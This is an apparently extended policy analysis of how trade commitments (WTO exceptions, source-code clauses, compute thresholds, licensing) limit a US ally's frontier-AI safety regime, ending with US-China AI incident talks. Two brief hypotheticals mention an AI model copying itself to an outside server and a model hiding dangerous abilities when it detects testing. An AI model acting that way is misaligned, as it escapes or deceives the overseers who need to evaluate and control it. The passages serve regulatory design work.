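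This mutual dependence protects some members better than others. A country without an essential company or mineral has little to withhold in return. Even the Netherlands would struggle to use ASML as a threat, because ASML's machines contain American parts that the United States could restrict. Elcano adds that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining power.

The EU has a further difficulty because different authorities control its leverage and its AI rules. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's most advanced machines, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on frontier models. If the US delayed chip deliveries after the Commission restricted an OpenAI model, the Commission could not block exports of ASML's machines on its own. It would have to persuade the Dutch government to risk the sales of the country's most valuable company over a Commission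 decision.

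## Which parts of a national AI safety regime are exposed

A government can choose what its AI law requires, even though it can't quickly end its dependence on American chips and models. Consider a hypothetical mid-sized US ally that wants its own safety regime for frontier models. It belongs to the WTO and the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and it has a reciprocal trade agreement in force with the same terms as Malaysia's. Its largest AI developer trains smaller models than the leading American developers do. Trade law would let this country do most of what it wants. It would face the most legal risk if it sought to inspect a model's internals or require official approval before a release.

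### Eight parts of a regime

The table gives the clause that American officials would most likely cite against each part. The last column rates how confident a neutral lawyer could be about the legal risk, not how likely Washington is to complain.

| Part of the regime | Clause the US could invoke | Best answer | Legal risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Non-discrimination in digital services | The same short form for every developer above the threshold | Low | High |
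| Published safety plans | Ban on forcing companies to reveal proprietary knowledge | Companies may remove trade secrets before publication | Low | High |
| Incident reports | The same ban | A report describes what happened, not how the model works | Low | High |
| Independent audits | Source-code clause, whose exception names only regulators and courts | The auditor works for the regulator | Medium | Medium |
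| Pre-deployment testing by a state body | Non-discrimination; the conformity clause if the model is part of a good | The same behavioural test for everyone; health and security exceptions | Low for online models, high for goods | Medium |
| Standing access to weights or code | Ban on forced access to source code and proprietary knowledge | General or security exceptions only | High | High for code, medium for weights |
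| Licence to release | Promises not to limit the number of service suppliers | Published criteria that any developer can meet | Medium | Low |
| Local representative | Ban on requiring a local office | Accept an agent, such as a law firm | Medium | Medium |

Rules on registration, safety plans and incident reports require a developer to describe its conduct rather than disclose its technology. For example, a company can report that a model copied itself to an outside server without revealing any code. Safety plans are slightly more exposed, because a detailed account of how a company tests its models might count as proprietary knowledge.

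Jones and colleagues suggest that treaties should define audits and other assessments by their function, so that the exception covers work done "by or on behalf of" a regulator. The ally can have its audits done by or for a regulator even if its treaty lacks this wording. It would find it harder to give trade unions or consumer groups a right to inspect a system before an employer or shop starts using it. Jones and colleagues note that even Britain's newer treaties do not cover such groups.

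A licence raises a different problem, because WTO members have promised not to limit the number of suppliers of the services listed in their schedules. In the 2005 gambling case, the appeal judges treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. A licence that any developer can earn probably isn't a quota, because it doesn't cap the number of suppliers, but a refusal to license any model above a certain size might be. The confidence rating in the table is low because no panel appears to have considered an AI licence, and because the answer depends on what each country promised about computer services, often in the 1990s.

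The Pacific agreement bars its members from requiring foreign service suppliers to keep a local office. The United States is not a member, but under terms like Malaysia's it receives the services commitments that its ally has made to others, so the ban would also protect American companies. A duty to appoint a local representative, like South Korea's, could probably survive if companies can meet it by naming an agent, such as a local law firm, because that does not amount to opening an office.

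A country would not fully protect its AI safety law by passing it before signing a trade deal. According to CCIA, Argentina, Ecuador, Indonesia and Jordan promised to address existing barriers to services trade as well as avoid new ones.

### What "necessary" requires

If one of these rules breaches a trade commitment, the ally can invoke the general exceptions, which cover only measures "necessary" for an aim such as protecting health. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons fits the health exception easily. For a test for biased hiring, the ally would have to rely on the public morals exception or the exception for enforcing other laws, such as equality law. A government can invoke public order only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

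In a 2000 ruling on beef, the WTO's appeal judges interpreted "necessary" as much closer to "indispensable" than to "helpful". South Korea had made shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, so that nobody could pass one off as the other. The judges saw no need for this, because Korea dealt with similar frauds through ordinary inspections and fines. An ally that let companies certify their own medical software might likewise have to explain why it requires an official test before a chatbot can be released.

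A panel weighs the importance of the rule's aim, how much the rule contributes to it, and how much the rule restricts trade. It then considers whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. The complaining country has to name the alternatives, and the defending government needs to rebut only those. This makes the test easier to meet than Domínguez de Olazábal suggests in calling it a high and "often insurmountable" threshold because the government must prove that it chose the least restrictive means.

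France passed the test in 2001, when Canada challenged its ban on asbestos. Canada proposed that France allow controlled use instead, but the judges said France was entitled to aim for no further exposure, which controlled use could not guarantee. They also accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a respected source. That matters for AI because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are. But France could point to decades of deaths from asbestos, whereas a government that tests whether models can help make biological weapons hopes to act before anyone dies.

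The government would therefore have to show that the test is likely to reduce the danger. In a 2007 case on Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres, the judges said a government may show this by reasoning from evidence, without measured results. Brazil still lost, partly because it had exempted tyres from its South American trade partners for reasons unrelated to health. An ally that excused its own developer from a safety test would probably lose for a similar reason.

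The WTO's security exceptions require less proof of necessity but apply in fewer circumstances. In 2019 a panel on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade held that a government may define its own essential security interests in good faith, but that a war or other emergency in international relations must actually exist and the measure must be plausibly connected to it. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because worldwide overcapacity was not such an emergency. Routine peacetime testing of every model would probably not qualify either, but emergency checks after a foreign state had used an AI model to attack the ally's power grid would have a much better chance.

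The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and maintains that each country judges its own security needs. That position would make it awkward for American officials to question an ally's claim that it needs a test for security reasons.

Even a good legal defence may not settle the dispute. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government can usually block a ruling by appealing it. The agreements on reciprocal trade provide no panel to hear disputes. The ally would therefore use the exceptions mainly to persuade Washington, other governments and its own parliament that it had kept its commitments.

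### A computing threshold that catches only American companies

Suppose the ally's law applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Five American developers have trained models above that threshold. The ally's leading developer has used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. The five American companies must register, publish safety plans and undergo tests, but the local company is exempt. Washington complains that the law is discriminatory in effect.

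A panel applying WTO rules on services would first ask whether the local and American models compete. They probably do, since a bank choosing a chatbot might consider both. The panel would then ask whether the law worsens the American suppliers' competitive position. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the appeal judges held that a government's purpose matters only under the exceptions. The ally's law could well fail this second test, because its costs fall on five foreign companies and no domestic one.

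The ally can cite a 2005 case about cigarettes in the Dominican Republic. Every seller had to post a bond of the same size, which cost importers more per cigarette because they sold fewer. The judges found no discrimination because the difference came from the importers' market share, not their foreign origin. The ally could argue that the costs of its rules likewise depend on the size of a training run. If the local developer used four times as much computing for its next model, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and have the same obligations.

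The ally can also cite a footnote in the Pacific agreement's services chapter that lets a panel consider from the start whether a rule distinguishes between suppliers on the basis of "legitimate public welfare objectives". If American companies benefit from the chapter's promises, the ally can argue that they must also accept its qualifications.

Much would then depend on how the government chose the threshold. A technical paper linking larger training runs to dangerous abilities would help the government's case. The case would be weaker if officials had first proposed 10²⁵ and raised the figure after the local developer complained, or if a minister had promised to make Silicon Valley pay. The law should also let the regulator designate a smaller model with equally dangerous abilities, as the EU's does, and the regulator should be willing to use that power against the local company.

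An ally with a well-documented threshold would probably win before a neutral panel. But under the agreement on reciprocal trade, the United States would itself decide whether the non-discrimination promise covers discriminatory effects and whether the ally had broken it.

### What American states already require

The ally could borrow its threshold from California, whose law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶ operations. The law has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. The state has already opened registration. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits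 of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

These three laws cover registration, safety plans, incident reports and audits. None appears to require a licence, a state test before release or standing access to weights, so they offer less help with the most exposed parts of the ally's regime.

The state laws make it hard to describe the same duties abroad as an attack on American firms, especially if the ally accepts a copy of the report that a developer has already filed in New York. They are not a formal defence to a charge of discrimination, which depends on how the ally treats foreign and domestic companies. They may also matter under Section 301. When USTR decides whether a foreign practice is unreasonable, it must take into account the opportunities that foreign companies have in the United States, and a foreign developer doing business in California must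 follow California's law.

American officials can answer that the federal government did not write these laws and dislikes many of them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, so he can object to a Californian rule and a foreign copy of it without contradicting himself. His administration would be less consistent if it objected to incident reporting or early testing in general, because it has told developers to report security incidents and has asked to test new models before Britain does.

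### A test that every model must pass before release

The ally's most ambitious plan is to have a state institute examine every frontier model before release. Whether this complies with the source-code clause depends on what the institute asks to see.

If the institute only sends the model questions through an API, the source-code clause does not apply on any ordinary reading, so the institute doesn't need the exception for a "specific" investigation or inspection. The United States could still complain about discrimination, but that complaint is weak when the local developer must pass the same test.

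But if every developer must also provide its source code, access becomes a condition of doing business, which the clause forbids, so the ally needs the exception. It would argue that each examination is specific because it concerns one named model and has its own file, questions and closing date. The United States would answer that an examination everyone must undergo is not specific. The United States would have the better argument, since otherwise any government could get round the ban by opening a file on each company. A demand for the weights would be even harder to defend, because the exception does not mention them.

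The ally can avoid most of this by testing in two stages. The institute first gives every model the behavioural test. If the results raise a particular concern, the institute records it and asks to see whatever would resolve it. For instance, testers might find that a model refuses to help with a virus when it is obviously being tested but gives usable advice when the same request looks like ordinary laboratory work. The institute could then record that finding, explain why more questions won't settle the matter, and examine the relevant code on the developer's own machines, which is a specific examination in the normal sense of the words.

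*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. A company would first disclose its system's error rates, which it can do without giving away trade secrets. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group, the company would have to justify them or disclose more. The article is about companies that use secrecy to hide bad decisions, but its argument also applies to safety testing. A company's claim of secrecy deserves scrutiny because the company benefits from being believed.

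The serious weakness of two-stage testing is that a model could hide its dangerous abilities throughout the behavioural test and so never reach the second stage. The ally could respond by fully examining some models chosen at random. A random check of one named model could reasonably be called "specific", since inspections do not normally depend on suspicion. It carries more legal risk than a check based on a finding, but much less than a demand for everyone's code.

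### Goods and services

The same test would face stricter rules if the model came inside a product. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires that rules on product characteristics and testing restrict trade no more than necessary to meet a legitimate aim. It applies to goods, and under its annex "services are excluded". The conformity clauses in the agreements on reciprocal trade also cover goods. CCIA calls these clauses "particularly relevant" to AI-enabled technologies, by which it means AI-enabled hardware, cloud infrastructure and connected devices. Neither the WTO agreement nor these clauses give Washington a good argument against testing a chatbot that people use through a website.

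A model that users download and run themselves is harder to classify. WTO members have never agreed whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service. In a 2009 case about China, the appeal judges treated the electronic distribution of music as a service, which suggests they would have treated a downloaded model the same way. A model that arrives inside a delivery robot is plainly part of a good.

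Around 70 WTO members, including the United States, have accepted licensing rules specific to services, which require objective and transparent criteria and impartial processing of applications. These rules affect how the ally runs a licensing scheme more than whether it may have one. An institute that kept developers waiting without a timetable would be vulnerable to challenge even if its test were reasonable.

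### Market size and testing capacity

The law may matter less to a developer than whether a market is profitable enough to justify the ally's test. Suppose preparing for the test costs $3 million and delays a launch by two months. If the model would earn $60 million in profit in its first year in that country, the delay costs about $10 million more, and the developer still has good reason to take the test. If it would earn only $3 million, preparation alone uses up the year's profit, and the developer might launch there later or not at all. The EU's large market therefore lets it impose requirements that would drive companies away from a smaller one.

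If American companies stay away, the ally's hospitals and software firms lose tools they may already depend on. The ally's own developer could replace some of these tools, but probably not the most capable ones. Blocking a dangerous model domestically would not stop criminals abroad from using it against the ally, so a duty to report incidents may be more useful than the power to block a release.

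Testing capacity also limits the regime. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical specialists and still depends on developers' help. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe that established regulators such as data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways. With fifteen testers, the ally might manage a few good evaluations at a time. If developers had to wait a long time for tests, American officials could complain more convincingly about the delay than about the tests themselves.

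### Secure access, recognition and joint testing

Testing a model on its developer's own machines reduces the legal risk and the danger of theft, but it lets the developer influence what the testers see. Zaccour and colleagues measured how much poor access can distort an audit by simulating audits of two small models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. The audits checked whether each model treated different groups equally. Although this is one of the simplest tasks in auditing, common ways of trimming and anonymizing the records sharply increased the auditors' errors.

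Frontier models are very different, and the experiment did not test for dangerous abilities, but it suggests that the law should specify the minimum access a test needs. The ally could require a version of the model without its outer safeguards, enough queries for a reliable result, and a digital fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint would let officials confirm later, without seeing the weights, that the company released the model they had tested.

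The ally could also accept tests that another country has already run. This would save money and address the complaint that American companies must pass the same test repeatedly. WTO rules allow a government to recognize one country's service licences if it gives other countries a chance to show that theirs are as good. An ally that accepted British results would therefore have to consider American and Japanese ones too.

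Recognition also carries a risk that the ally will have to accept weaker tests than it wants. For goods, most partners in the agreements on reciprocal trade that CCIA reproduces must treat American testing bodies no worse than their own. Ecuador may meet its duty by accepting a supplier's own declaration for products that American authorities monitor after sale. El Salvador agreed not to consider a standards body's location or private status when deciding whether its standards are international, so a safety standard written by an American industry group might qualify. These clauses do not apply to online models, for which the ally should recognize only tests that meet its published criteria.

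Joint testing helps small markets most. If five countries that each brought a developer $3 million in yearly profit shared a single test, the developer would prepare once and gain access to $15 million a year. Washington would also have to weigh retaliation against five allies instead of one, though it might offer one of them a lower tariff to leave. A partner with terms like Malaysia's must consult Washington about certain digital trade agreements. A memorandum between testing institutes probably isn't such an agreement, so the group could reduce its legal exposure by setting up the scheme as an arrangement between regulators.

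### Writing AI exceptions into treaties

A government that is still negotiating can ask for better wording. Britain's digital trade agreement with Ukraine lets regulators, courts and designated testing bodies demand source code "in furtherance of" an investigation or inspection, and omits the word "specific". Jones and colleagues read this wording as allowing checks before a product goes on sale. Britain's agreement with Singapore also exempts the monitoring of compliance with codes of conduct and standards, which would suit a regime built on published safety plans.

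Jones and colleagues still see gaps in these texts. The British agreements do not define a designated testing body, so a private AI auditor can't be sure it qualifies. The exceptions also omit mediation and other ways of settling disputes out of court, where a dismissed worker might need to know how an algorithm rated her. The group would rather remove source-code clauses. If governments keep them, the group recommends a broad exemption for regulation, like the one the EU has for personal data, so that negotiators need not amend the text whenever the technology changes. It also suggests an article obliging both sides to "uphold and respect" the right to regulate harms from AI.

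Defenders of source-code clauses can fairly object that an exemption for any AI regulation would let a government claim a safety purpose to obtain code for a local competitor. A narrower exemption could meet that concern by allowing access to code, weights and training records for an assessment of serious risks, done by or for a public body, under strict confidentiality and on the same terms for domestic developers.

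Negotiators would also have to address encryption clauses. Many digital trade chapters bar governments from demanding proprietary information about a product's encryption or requiring a particular encryption method. Jones and colleagues warn that developers might encrypt their systems to escape scrutiny. An exception to the source-code clause alone could therefore leave a regulator with code it could not read.

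The United States may refuse a broader exception, since all ten of its recent agreements limit the exception to source code and the algorithms in it. But Malaysia obtained exceptions for critical infrastructure and financial regulation that most other partners did not, so the American text seems open to some negotiation.

### Safety commitments made through trade talks

Trade agreements can also encourage governments to do more about AI safety. Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea has since joined. The agreement has no source-code clause, and its members agree to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. That promise is so mild that a government could hardly breach it, but the agreement gives officials a standing forum where they could later negotiate firmer duties, such as warning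 one another within 72 hours of a dangerous incident.

The United States and China made a promise of this kind in September 2026, through officials who were also negotiating tariffs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September but kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer joined the meeting, which Bessent called a success "on trade and AI", according to *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026). The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), also places the discussion of AI within consultations on economic and trade issues.

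After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the US and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. At the same summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

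Neither government is known to have made the tariff cuts depend on the AI channel. The trade talks helped more modestly, by giving senior officials a regular meeting where they could add AI to the agenda. Leaving chips out probably helped too, because China could agree to share warnings without first settling its largest technology dispute with the United States.

In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An ally could quote that remark to an American official who called pre-deployment testing a trade barrier. The official could reply that comparing methods is different from requiring tests, and that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

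Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. The published summaries of the incident channel do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or explain how either side would check the other's account. Neither government appears to have announced that the AI dialogue round due in November took place. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled.
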